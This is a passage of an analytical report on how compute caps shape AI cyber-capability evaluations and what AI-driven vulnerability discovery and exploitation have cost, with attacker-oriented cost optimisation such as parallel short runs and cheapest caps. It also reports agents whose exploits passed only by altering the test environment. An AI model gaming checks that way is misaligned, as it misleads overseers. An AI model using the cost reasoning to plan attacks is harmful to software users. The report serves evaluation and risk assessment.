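Kassianik and colleagues compared eight models on the 39 Cybench puzzles, with three runs per puzzle. For most models, they capped spending at $2.10 per run and counted a run as a failure if it went over the cap. The cap for DeepSeek v4 Pro was $0.75. The logs for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna show no cap set in advance, although the published table groups them with the $2.10 models. They took token costs from the test software's records or, where necessary, reconstructed them from token counts and price lists.

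The published costs per solved puzzle are about three times the actual cost per success. Each is the cost of all three passes through the benchmark divided by the number of puzzles solved in an average pass. For example, the reported cost for Claude Opus 4.8 is $94.58. One pass is 39 runs capped at $2.10 each, which can't cost much more than $81.90, so the reported cost must cover more than one pass. Yet the published $3.18 comes from dividing it by 29.7 solved puzzles, which is 76% of 39. Opus succeeded in 89 of its 117 runs across the three passes, so each success cost $1.06.

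The table gives the corrected figures, with the counts of runs worked out from the published percentages.

| Model | Cap | Solved | Refused | Failed otherwise | Published cost per solve | Corrected cost per success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | None set in advance | 110 | 7 | 0 | $1.16 | $0.39 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $2.10 | 101 | 0 | 16 | $1.45 | $0.48 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | None set in advance | 93 | 10 | 14 | $1.31 | $0.44 |
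| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.10 | 89 | 5 | 23 | $3.18 | $1.06 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $0.80 | 89 | 0 | 28 | $1.03 | $0.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.10 | 77 | 39 | 1 | $1.43 | $0.48 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro (114 runs) | $0.75 | 50 | 0 | 64 | $3.78 | $1.29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $2.10 | 11 | 106 | 0 | $0.42 | $0.14 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $2.10 | 0 | 117 | 0 | None | None |

The correction doesn't change the order of the models, but it matters when comparing these costs with other studies or with what an attacker could earn. GPT-5.5's true cost may be slightly below $0.39, because the reported total may include three earlier attempts at the benchmark that failed when the researchers hit a usage quota.

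These figures are all pooled across puzzles, so they don't show the cost of solving a hard one. When estimating success rates, Kassianik and colleagues account for differences between puzzles by bootstrapping: they resample whole puzzles, keeping each puzzle's three runs together. This gives GPT-5.5's 94% success rate a 95% interval of 87% to 99%.

Kassianik and colleagues published refusals separately from other failures, so readers can also see how much refusals affect the success rates. They classified a run as a refusal if the provider's filter blocked it, or if the model apologized or declined without using a tool. They stopped the run at that point and scored it as a failure. GPT-5.5 solved the puzzle in every run that it didn't refuse, and Terra did so in 77 out of 78. Their success rates of 94% and 66% therefore mostly measure how often they refused. The refused runs might have been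 harder, so this doesn't prove that Terra could solve the puzzle in nearly every run.

#### Replaying runs under a lower cap

Kassianik and colleagues calculated the $0.80 row for DeepSeek v4 Flash from the records of the runs capped at $2.10, marking a run as failed once its spending passed $0.80. This avoids paying for new runs and removes the random differences between one set of runs and another. Raising the cap from $0.80 to $2.10 brought 12 more successes for an extra $18.45, or about $1.54 each, compared with $0.34 each for the first 89. The cost per success therefore depends on the cap as well as the model.

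Other models gained different amounts from spending beyond $0.80. In an earlier set of runs, Opus's success rate rose from 56% to 74%. GPT-5.5's rose by less than three percentage points because it had usually solved the puzzle before reaching $0.80.

A replay can't show what would happen with a higher cap than the original. For example, replaying the DeepSeek v4 Pro runs showed no gain, but those runs had stopped at $0.75. A replay is also accurate only if the agent would have worked the same way with less money, which may not be true of an agent that knows its budget and plans around it.

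#### The contrast with defensive work

Kassianik and colleagues also gave the models 31 questions from Boss of the SOC, an exercise in investigating a website defacement and a ransomware infection from recorded logs. Raising the spending cap helped much less here. When they doubled DeepSeek v4 Flash's cap from $2.10 to $4.20 in a new set of runs, its score rose only from 73.0% to 73.9%, well within the margin of error. The new runs also cost less in total, $39.29 compared with $43.50.

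Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, at 93.9%, with 603 tool calls, while Flash made 4,450 calls at the lower cap. Kassianik and colleagues argue that extra spending on a hacking puzzle buys more exploration and more chances to recover from a false start, whereas in an investigation it often pays for more searches after the agent has already missed the important clue.

The defensive results are weaker evidence, though, because the exercise is old and public. Opus scored 50% from the questions alone, without tools or access to the logs, and 75% when it also had the answers to earlier questions. Models may have memorized some of the answers in training, and a larger budget can't improve a memorized answer. The contrast might therefore be partly a result of the test, and measuring how much defenders gain from spending more would require new incidents.

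## Setting the compute budget for a test

Testers always cap the tokens, money, time or turns (rounds of the agent's loop) that a run can use. Changing this cap changes both the success rate and the cost per success, as the replayed DeepSeek v4 Flash runs showed, so neither figure means much unless the cap is reported with it.

A run that reaches the compute cap counts as a failure, even if the agent was a few commands away from the flag. A capped success rate is therefore a lower bound on what the same agent could do with a larger budget. A low score may mean that the model can't do the task, or only that the testers stopped the runs early.

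Readers often can't tell which, because reports omit the cap. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) checked 61 published sources on seven benchmarks. The token limit was missing from 42 of the sources, and the cost limit from 57.

### Drawing a capability curve

A capability curve shows the success rate at every budget up to the cap. McFadyen and colleagues draw it from a single set of long runs. For each run, they record how many tokens the agent had used when it first succeeded. The success rate at a budget of t tokens is then

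S(t) = (runs that succeeded within t tokens) / (all runs)

Suppose an agent makes five runs at a task, each capped at 50 million tokens. One succeeds after 3 million tokens, another after 20 million, and the other three fail. The curve of success rate against token budget is at zero up to 3 million tokens, at 20% from there to 20 million, and at 40% from there to the cap. Averaging over many tasks smooths out the steps. The token axis is usually logarithmic, so equal distances along it multiply the budget by the same factor.

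Testers can instead run the agent separately at each budget, which costs more but lets them tell the agent its limit. METR (2026), a research non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, thinks agents should ideally know their budget, but says it is unclear how much difference this makes.

Long runs also need software that summarizes the earlier parts of the run, because a model can only read a limited amount of text at once. A turn limit or a timeout can end runs well before they reach the token cap, and the curve then flattens for reasons unrelated to the model.

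### What larger budgets revealed

In a joint study published in March 2026, AISI raised its cap to 50 million tokens per run and Irregular raised its cap to 1,000 turns. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than typical tests allow. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

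In AISI's tests, success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is 25 points over about 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. At this rate, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per run, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million.

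AISI's runs cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. Irregular's runs cost an average of under $1 for easier challenges and up to $20 for medium and most hard ones, though a few hard challenges averaged close to $100 per run.

AISI cautions that there were too few runs to estimate the true success rates precisely, so the curves could shift with more data. The study also doesn't show exactly how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the software around them. But older models gained less than newer ones from the same kind of software, so the models must account for some of the gain.

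Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues explain the steady rise in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*. On any single task, successful runs tend to need similar numbers of tokens, at least on a logarithmic scale, so as the budget grows, the success rate stays near zero, climbs steeply and then levels off. The climb happens at different budgets for different tasks, and averaging many of these curves gives a smooth slope. A steady average rise therefore doesn't mean that doubling the budget will help on the task an attacker cares about.

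### Why the cost per success falls and then rises

A higher cap can only raise the success rate, but it also makes every failed run more expensive. The expected cost per success at a given cap is

cost per success = (mean spend per run under the cap) / (chance of success under the cap)

Take an invented task on which 2% of runs succeed after spending $1, another 18% after $4 and another 5% after $15. The remaining 75% never succeed and spend whatever the cap allows. With a $5 cap, the mean spend is

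0.02 × $1 + 0.18 × $4 + 0.80 × $5 = $4.74

and 20% of runs succeed, so a success costs about $24. The same calculation for two other caps gives:

| Cap | Mean spend per run | Success rate | Cost per success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 | $1.00 | 2% | $50 |
| $5 | $4.74 | 20% | $24 |
| $20 | $16.49 | 25% | $66 |

With the $1 cap, the attacker abandons nearly every run just before it could succeed. With the $20 cap, the attacker spends an extra $11.75 per run to raise the success rate by five percentage points, or $235 for each extra success. Raising a cap lowers the cost per success only while each extra success costs less than the current average.

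A cap of exactly $4 gives the lowest cost per success here, at $19.70. An attacker who stops each run at $4 gets about a 5% chance of success per dollar. Continuing a failed run from $4 to $15 would cost another $11 for a 6% chance, or about 0.6% per dollar, so starting a new run is much better value.

AISI and Irregular both found this fall and rise on subsets of their difficult challenges. According to AISI, the curve rises because extra budget eventually goes mostly to runs in which the model has made a fatal mistake, gone down a dead end, or met a problem it can't solve. AISI suggests that testers look for the lowest point of the curve, so that they don't overestimate the cost of a success or pay for unproductive tokens.

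Testers shouldn't stop their runs at that point, though. In the invented case, a test capped at $4 would miss the runs that succeed at $15. On a real benchmark, the late successes may be on tasks that no short run can solve. It is safer to test with a high cap and calculate the cheapest cap from the records afterwards.

The cheapest cap also suits only an attacker who can retry repeatedly. An attacker who expects to get one try would prefer the 25% chance to the 20% chance, unless they value the extra money more than the target.

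### One long run or several short ones

An attacker with $20 to spend on the invented task can make one run capped at $20, which succeeds 25% of the time, or four independent runs capped at $5 each, at least one of which succeeds 59% of the time. Researchers call the first approach serial spending and the second parallel spending.

Parallel spending works better here because most successes come early. If every success took at least $15, the four short runs would all fail. Jorgensen and colleagues' finding about single tasks suggests that this situation is common. When successes cluster around a certain number of tokens, runs that stop well short of it almost never succeed, however many there are.

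McFadyen and colleagues measured the trade-off on five benchmarks that don't test hacking. The closest to hacking is TerminalBench, where agents carry out tasks on a command line. With a total of 10 million tokens, one long run solved 65.7% of the tasks on average, while ten runs of 1 million tokens together solved 72.0%, counting a task as solved if any run solved it. Ten runs beat one only when the total budget reached somewhere between 5 and 10 million tokens, because with smaller budgets each of the ten runs was too short to get far enough. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

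*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gives a method for deciding when to start a new session. It follows four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and compares the quality of their solutions with what independent attempts would produce. At first, a longer session improves solutions faster than independent attempts would, but its gains later slow down. After the two rates cross for the last time, additional tokens improve results more in a new session. The crossing point differs between systems and tasks, so testers have to measure it for the hacking tasks they care about.

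### Longer tasks need more tokens

In July 2026, AISI followed up the March study with *More compute, more capability*, a broader analysis of the compute that agents use while working on a task. It compares the tokens an agent needs with the time a skilled human needs for the same work, not the clock time the agent takes. For each of 78 hacking puzzles and 211 software engineering tasks, AISI took the smallest number of tokens with which any tested model had succeeded.

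Token use and human task time follow a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. If tokens grow as human time raised to that power, a task ten times as long needs between 5 and 10 times as many tokens. But AISI also says that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week's work. Those round figures grow faster than human time, so they fit better if human time grows as tokens raised to the power 0.7 to 1.0. The two readings would give a tester very different token budgets for a week-long attack.

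Evidence from mathematics is mixed as well. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found that on a set of mathematical programming problems, GPT-5.4's tokens per correct answer grew more slowly than human time, as human time to the power 0.64. That result excludes problems the model solved less than half the time. The only fits in which tokens grew faster than human time came from agents, which are closer to a hacking setup.

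A fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first, whatever the exact exponent. For example, AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32 steps of its cyber range The Last Ones, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 runs with a cap of 100 million tokens, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 runs, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The network had no active defenders, and setting off alerts carried no penalty, so these runs could go on far longer than many real intrusions.

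### How the cap changes the time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. AISI uses a success rate of 80%. It timed human experts on over a third of the short hacking puzzles in its suite and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

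The doubling time of the best models' horizon has become a common measure of progress. In November 2025, AISI estimated it at 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Leaving out any single model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend by a wide margin.

AISI's low cap keeps the suite hard enough for the newest models and makes results comparable over the years. In its July analysis, AISI found that raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon of frontier models from roughly 2 hours to 14. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. If a horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a trend 60% steeper would double it every 2.9 months.

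The 14-hour figure is less certain than the 2-hour one. In May, the longest task in the suite took 12 hours and only six took 8 hours or more, so the 14-hour figure probably depends on extending the fitted curve beyond the longest task.

Increasing the token budget twentyfold lengthened the horizon only sevenfold. This is some evidence that the number of tokens needed to succeed reliably grows faster than the time a human needs for the task, although the horizon also depends on how often the model makes mistakes that it can't fix with any number of tokens.

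A separate study by the safety research firm Lyptus Research found a similar effect. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the study's time horizons, the length of task a model completes half the time, doubled every 9.8 months from 2019 and every 5.7 months from 2024. With 2 million tokens, the best models had horizons of about three hours. A summary of the study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, adds that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when the researchers reran its failures with 10 million tokens. Part of that rise may come from the second attempt itself, since some failed runs would have succeeded on a rerun even with 2 million tokens.

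These larger budgets are small compared with the cost of human labor. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates increases in spending on agents that come from larger tasks from those that come from using more compute relative to what a human would cost for the same task. At the $500,000 salary that Rodriguez and colleagues assumed, 14 hours of an expert's time costs about $3,400. The most expensive run in AISI's March study cost less than 2% of that.

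### When the curve is still rising

McFadyen and colleagues use a simple test for whether a curve has flattened. They take the gain in success rate over the last doubling of the budget and convert it to a gain per tenfold increase:

g = (S(cap) − S(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2)

The curve counts as flat if g is below 1 percentage point. On AISI's hacking puzzles, g was still above that threshold for all ten models at 50 million tokens, so the best available evidence doesn't show how well any of them would do with an unlimited budget.

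However, luck in a single run can decide whether the curve counts as flat. A model makes 355 runs, five on each of 71 puzzles. One success between 25 and 50 million tokens gives a g of 0.9, and two give 1.9.

A curve can also flatten for different reasons. On The Last Ones, the curves of the weakest and strongest of five models both flattened before 100 million tokens. The weakest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had probably reached the limit of its skill, while the strongest, the newer Mythos Preview, was already completing most of the steps.

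MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* states more confidently that curves level off. MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, found a plateau in every release period it examined, but the largest useful budget grew over time. A cap that was high enough for last year's models may therefore be too low for this year's.

If the score is still rising at the compute cap, the testers can raise the cap or publish the score as a lower bound, along with the slope of the curve at that point. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it sets by checking whether extra compute still lets a model solve new tasks. For a risk assessment, this is more useful than checking the average score alone, which can keep rising just because the model solves tasks it could already solve more reliably.

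METR describes another option: fix the score and report the compute needed to reach it. For example, a tester might report that a model reaches 50% success at 8 million tokens. This works when success rises with compute, but it gives no figure for a model that never reaches the target.

Testers need to use the same range of budgets for each model they compare. On the hacking puzzles, McFadyen and colleagues' estimates imply that the newest model needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest on tasks they could solve. On the 27 puzzles that every model could solve, it needed about 40% as many. The newer models also solved harder tasks and succeeded more consistently, and these gains accounted for most of the progress across the benchmarks. A comparison at one small budget can miss much of this progress.

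### What this testing costs

At AISI's average of about $10 a run, testing one model five times on each of 71 puzzles costs about $3,550. Testing ten models costs about $35,500, and measuring rare successes costs more because it takes more runs.

Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives figures from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests agents on coding, web and science tasks. Its organizers spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or less than $2 each. Doing every run eight times to measure reliability would cost about $320,000.

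By testing fewer tasks, researchers have cut the compute for benchmarks of simple questions by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. For agents, the best method cuts compute by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. It keeps the tasks that past models solved 30% to 70% of the time. It is a poor choice for finding new dangers because it drops the tasks that no model has solved yet.

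Testers can save money more safely by stopping every run at a low cap, saving its state, and resuming only the runs that haven't succeeded. If an agent always solves a task cheaply in this first stage, they can move the money to harder tasks.

Testers can also answer some questions with short runs alone. Jorgensen and colleagues could tell successive generations of models apart using statistical fits to 20 runs stopped at 1 million tokens. Their full test allowed five runs on each of 107 tasks and 50 million tokens per run, or up to 26.75 billion tokens per model. But they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve, so testers still need long runs to find out whether an attack has become possible.

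## What it has cost to find and exploit software flaws

Published costs for AI work on software flaws range from five cents to $20,000, largely because they cover different tasks. Some studies report the cost of finding a previously unknown flaw. Others report the cost of reproducing a disclosed flaw, which means setting up the vulnerable software and producing an input that triggers the flaw. Others report the cost of producing a working exploit.

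The work needed to exploit a flaw after reproducing it depends on the software. On a badly written website, an input that triggers the flaw may already open a forbidden file, leaving little more to do. In a modern browser, such an input usually just crashes a process, and most of the work remains.

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang, Bindu, Gupta and Kang published an early and widely quoted cost for exploits. They gave GPT-4 agents descriptions of disclosed flaws. A run cost $3.52 on average and 40% of runs succeeded, so each successful exploit cost $8.80. Unlike many later figures, this is an expected cost per success, which includes the cost of failed runs. In 2025, the US military research agency DARPA reported an average cost of about $152 per task in the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, where automated systems found and patched flaws planted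 in open-source software. This average is per task attempted, so it isn't the cost per flaw.

### The winning run and the search

In April 2026, Anthropic published the costs of using Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered only to selected partners, to find software flaws. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe using it to search OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. They made about a thousand runs and told each agent to concentrate on a different file. In one run, the agent found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an outsider crash the machine over the network.

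That run cost under $50, and the thousand runs together cost under $20,000. Carlini and colleagues warn that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody can tell beforehand which run will succeed. An attacker would have had to pay for the search unless they already knew which file to look in and that the attempt would work.

The same gap appears whenever most runs fail. If a run succeeds with probability p and costs c on average, and the winning run costs w, then

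search cost / cost of the winning run = c / (p × w)

A success on Irregular's cryptographic challenge cost $224, 78 times the $2.87 spent on the successful run itself. For OpenBSD, the ratio is about 400.

The $20,000 is only a rough guide to what a second search would cost. With one success in a thousand runs, the exact 95% interval for the success rate is about 0.003% to 0.56%. At $20 a run, the expected cost per success is therefore between $3,600 and $790,000. This interval is calculated as if every run repeated the same task, but the runs were attempts on different files.

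An attacker can also stop as soon as they find the flaw. Suppose only one of a thousand files leads to it, a run on that file always finds it, and the attacker takes the files in random order. The search then takes about 500 runs on average and costs about $10,000. Carlini and colleagues improved on random order by asking the model to rate how likely each file was to contain a flaw, then starting with the highest-rated files.

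The OpenBSD search also produced several dozen other findings. If there were 36 findings in all, they cost less than about $560 each on average. That is the better figure for someone who can use any of the findings, such as a maintainer who wants to fix them all. The full $20,000 applies to someone who needs a flaw as serious as the main one, because Carlini and colleagues call that flaw the most critical they found in OpenBSD.

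None of these sums includes the cost of labor. The $20,000 covers the runs but not the time of the professional contractors Anthropic hired to check reports before sending them to maintainers. In 198 reports that they reviewed, the contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating 89% of the time.

### Searching FFmpeg twice

Carlini and colleagues also searched FFmpeg, a library that many programs use to handle video. They found a 16-year-old flaw and several other important ones in several hundred runs, which cost roughly $10,000. They don't give the total number of flaws, so readers can't calculate a cost per flaw. They think the 16-year-old flaw would be hard to turn into an exploit, so the $10,000 is a cost of finding flaws, not of exploiting them.

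The security company depthfirst then reported a much lower cost for finding flaws in the same software. Its *21 Zero-Days in FFmpeg* puts the total at roughly $1,000 for 21 new flaws, or about $48 each. The Next Web's *An AI agent found 21 zero-days in FFmpeg for $1,000* describes the $1,000 as spending on compute. Depthfirst had no access to Mythos Preview. Its agent validated each flaw by producing an input that triggered it.

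Depthfirst presents its cost as a tenth of Anthropic's, but the two totals cover different sets of flaws. The cost per flaw usually rises as a search goes on, because the easy flaws are found first. A team that stops after $1,000 will therefore look more efficient than one that continues to $10,000, even if their agents are equally good. In depthfirst's favor, it searched the code after Google and Anthropic had, so some of the easiest flaws had probably already been found. Depthfirst also sells the agent, and it doesn't say whether the $1,000 includes earlier scans that found nothing.

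Despite these doubts, almost any criminal could afford $1,000, and the company needed only models it could use without Anthropic's permission.

*Revelio* gives a price per project instead. Its system uses a cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to suggest possible flaws and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to confirm them. Scanning nine projects took about 24,000 model calls and cost roughly $300, or $18 to $46 per project. Scans that find nothing still cost money, so the cost per flaw also depends on how many flaws the scans confirmed.

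### Exploits for five cents

The lowest price is for finding and exploiting flaws in small JavaScript packages, which programmers download and build into their own software. Ni, Christodorescu and Jia (2026), in *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning*, built a chain of agents on GPT-5-mini, a cheap OpenAI model. One agent lists suspicious places in a package, another discards the unlikely ones, a third works out what an exploit would need, and a fourth writes and tests the exploit. The system gets up to three attempts at each package.

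Ni and colleagues report three averages, all of which count only payments for the model:

| Average | Cost | What happens to failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Per package | $0.089 | Included, but this is a cost per attempt |
| Per valid exploit, among packages the system exploited | $0.084 | Left out |
| Per valid exploit, counting several in one package | $0.050 | Included, but one package can supply several successes |

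The five-cent figure also depends on which packages were tested. Of the 1,036 packages in the study, 776 came from collections of packages with known vulnerable code, and an attacker looking for new flaws won't have such a list. The system produced valid exploits for 84% of the packages from public benchmarks and 94% of those from a private collection.

The other 260 packages are a better guide to the cost. Their developers had released or updated them in December 2025, and nobody had labeled them as vulnerable. The system produced valid exploits for 36 of them. At about nine cents a package, scanning all 260 would have cost roughly $23, or 65 cents for each package with a valid exploit. That is still very cheap, but it is 13 times the five-cent figure.

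Ni and colleagues collected 17,151 packages, used a simple text search to find those with suspicious code, and sampled these 260 from the matches, so they aren't a random sample of new software either. An attacker could filter packages the same way at almost no cost. The 65 cents is therefore a reasonable price for an attacker who filters first, but too low for one who runs the agents on every package.

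Checking the exploits could cost far more than generating them. On the new packages, 84 exploits passed the automatic tests, but human inspection confirmed only 36 as valid. Many of the others had worked only because the agent altered the test environment or used internal code that an outsider couldn't reach. If the expert from earlier, at about $4 a minute, spent ten minutes on each of the 84, the checking would cost $3,360, or $93 per valid exploit, over a hundred times as much as the model. Ni and colleagues applied a strict standard, so some of the rejected exploits may point to real flaws.

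The flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg needed less checking of this kind because they were mostly memory-handling errors, which existing tools can detect automatically. Carlini and colleagues sent Firefox's developers 112 flaws found by an earlier model, and all were real. They say they have no such near-perfect check for mistakes in a program's logic, such as a login page that lets the wrong person in.

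For packages this small, finding the flaw adds almost nothing to the cost. Ni and colleagues compared their system, which works without published reports of the flaws, with PoCGen, which starts from them. On 299 packages, PoCGen cost 9.7 cents per package and their system cost 8.5 cents. Searching a project like FFmpeg, which has about 1.5 million lines of code, is expensive, so a published report can save an attacker a lot of money.

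### Disclosed flaws for about three dollars

Two larger studies measured the cost of exploiting flaws that were already public. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) describes CVE-Genie, a group of agents that starts from an entry in the public catalog of flaws, rebuilds the vulnerable software and produces an exploit that a program can check. It succeeded on 428 of 841 flaws, at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw. If failures cost as much as successes, the cost per success is $5.44 (841 × $2.77 / 428). Part of this cost is for rebuilding the software, which an attacker who already has a running copy might not need to do.

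The second price comes from *The $3 Exploit* (2026), a press release in which the vendor Quantro Security says its agents wrote working exploits for 2,183 of 3,029 disclosed flaws (72%). The median exploit cost $2.83 in compute and took 11 minutes and 308,000 tokens.

Quantro Security doesn't say in the release whether the $2.83 includes the cost of the 846 flaws that the agents failed to exploit. If every attempt, failed or not, cost $2.83, the total cost per success would be $3.93. If a failure cost three times as much as a success, the total would be $6.12.

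An attacker planning to exploit thousands of flaws would also need the mean, not the median, to estimate the total cost. If three exploits cost $1, $3 and $50, the median is $3 but the mean is $18, and all three together cost $54. A few agent runs tend to cost far more than the rest, so Quantro's mean is probably higher than its median.

*The $3 Exploit* (Callahan, 2026) ran its tests from April to June 2026, and its selection of flaws leaned toward open-source software that testers can run in containers, which are isolated environments that a script can set up. The 72% success rate is therefore weak evidence about commercial products or devices such as routers, which are harder to obtain and run.

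Callahan describes checks that are stronger than a model's own report of success. Each exploit had to produce a sign of success that the testers had chosen in advance, fail to produce it on the patched version, and produce it only when the input was an actual attack. Another company, Loginsoft, checked 998 of the results, but it also supplied data for the study, so its review wasn't fully independent.

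CVE-Genie's $2.77 in 2025 and Quantro's $2.83 in 2026 are almost identical, but the two teams used different flaws and Quantro's agents succeeded more often, so the figures don't show that prices stayed the same.

### Exploits for defended software

In Heelan's experiment, agents wrote exploits for QuickJS, the small JavaScript interpreter mentioned earlier, with several defenses switched on. Heelan supplied the flaw, so the costs don't include finding it. A run with Claude Opus 4.5 that used the full limit of 30 million tokens cost about $30, and the agents solved most of the challenges in under an hour.

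The hardest challenge took GPT-5.2 about 50 million tokens and just over three hours. The winning run cost about $50, but Heelan was running four agents at once and puts the true cost at about $150. The whole search cost three times as much as the winning run, compared with about 400 times for OpenBSD. Some of the extra $100 may have saved time, because an attacker who runs four agents at once can use the first solution that any of them finds.

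These runs also show why the price per token from one task doesn't apply to another. Heelan paid about $1 per million tokens, while Quantro's medians work out at about $9 per million. The models may have differed, but long runs also contain a larger share of re-read text, which is billed at a lower rate. At Quantro's rate, Heelan's 50-million-token run would have cost about $460 instead of $50.

#### Linux

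Carlini and colleagues report the cost of two exploits against Linux. Both start from disclosed flaws and give full control of a machine to someone who already has an ordinary account on it. One cost under $1,000 and took half a day, and the other cost under $2,000 and took less than a day. Both need a permission that most well-secured machines don't grant.

These prices are for two successes that Carlini and colleagues picked out afterwards. They gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 flaws, the model selected 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts worked. If 21 worked and every attempt cost $1,500, the total would be $60,000, or about $2,900 per working exploit. The two examples were chosen to show off the model's abilities, and such exploits may cost more than most, so the real average could be quite different.

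Attacking Linux from outside was harder. After several thousand scans, Mythos Preview had found flaws that an outsider could trigger but hadn't managed to exploit any of them. Anthropic doesn't report what these scans cost, a figure that would help show how much protection Linux's defenses provide. If 3,000 scans cost $20 each, as in the OpenBSD search, the total would be $60,000. The rule of three would then put the expected cost of such an exploit above about $20,000 for that model and setup.

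Mythos Preview found a flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, and wrote an exploit that gives an outsider full control, after several hours of scanning hundreds of files. This is the most complete result in Anthropic's account, but Anthropic gives no cost for it.

#### Chrome's JavaScript engine

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested agents on 41 disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The agent received a description of each flaw and the patch that fixed it, so it didn't have to find the flaw. The paper measured how far the agent got, from reaching the faulty code to taking full control of V8 with its defenses on.

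They capped each run at 300 turns. They argue that a cap in dollars would penalize models whose providers charge more, and prices varied about tenfold among the models they tested. A turn cap makes sense for comparing skill, but it means nobody tuned these runs to be cheap. An attacker who stopped unpromising runs early might pay less.

On the benchmark's website, Lee and Brumley list the cheapest result at each stage. Reproducing a flaw cost as little as $0.32, the first components of an exploit cost $5, and full control cost $14. Each figure is the average cost of a run for one model on one flaw. The $14 figure is for GPT-5.5, and Lee and Brumley call it an outlier. On the flaws that Mythos Preview fully exploited, a run typically cost about $220, with a range of $72 to $360, though Lee and Brumley had to estimate that model's prices.

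Even the cheapest full exploit therefore cost 44 times as much as the cheapest reproduction. An exploit for an open-source web application may cost three dollars, but that figure is a poor guide to the cost of attacking a browser.

The $220 is the cost of one run, and it excludes the flaws on which the model never succeeded. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports that the whole search cost $36,428 for 122 runs of Mythos Preview, or $299 each. These appear to be the "nudged" runs, in which software automatically prompted the model to keep working or, near the limit, to finish.

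The website's results show 16 fully exploited flaws for the nudged runs. The Decoder gives 21, but *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is the total for the nudged and ordinary runs combined. Dividing $36,428 by 16 gives about $2,280 per exploited flaw, about ten times the $220.

Mythos Preview fully exploited 18 of the 41 flaws in the ordinary runs, which cost roughly $200 each on average. With three runs per flaw, that comes to about $1,400 per exploited flaw. Nudging raised the cost per run by about half without producing more full exploits. The difference between 16 exploits with nudging and 18 without could easily be luck, but the extra spending clearly didn't help much.

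GPT-5.5 cost far less than Mythos Preview in total, but not per exploited flaw. Its 123 runs, using OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, cost about $3,075. It took full control on one flaw in the ordinary runs and two in the nudged ones. The cost per exploited flaw was therefore about $3,075 if The Decoder's total covers the ordinary runs, or about $1,540 if it covers the nudged ones.

On the easiest flaw, however, GPT-5.5 probably cost less per exploit. Mythos Preview got the maximum score in all three ordinary runs, so each exploit cost an average of $72. A GPT-5.5 run cost $14, so an exploit would have cost $42 even if only one run in three had worked.

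Cheng and colleagues report that Anthropic ran the Claude tests itself and passed the transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who checked the results. The number of exploits is therefore more trustworthy than Mythos Preview's dollar costs.

### Newer models

Published cost figures lag well behind model releases. For example, Anthropic has reported that Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 0.78 on ExploitBench, but LLM Stats lists that score without the cost of the runs.

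The security vendor MindFort publishes costs for models from mid-2026 on its own benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol earned 192 points for $1,093 over several runs, or $5.69 a point. Claude Opus 4.8 earned about 157 points for $380, or $2.42 a point, and Grok 4.6 earned 114 points for $39 in a single run, or 34 cents a point. A cheaper model can apparently earn far more points per dollar than a costlier one, although a single run is weak evidence. MindFort uses its own scoring system, so the points can't be converted into a price per flaw.

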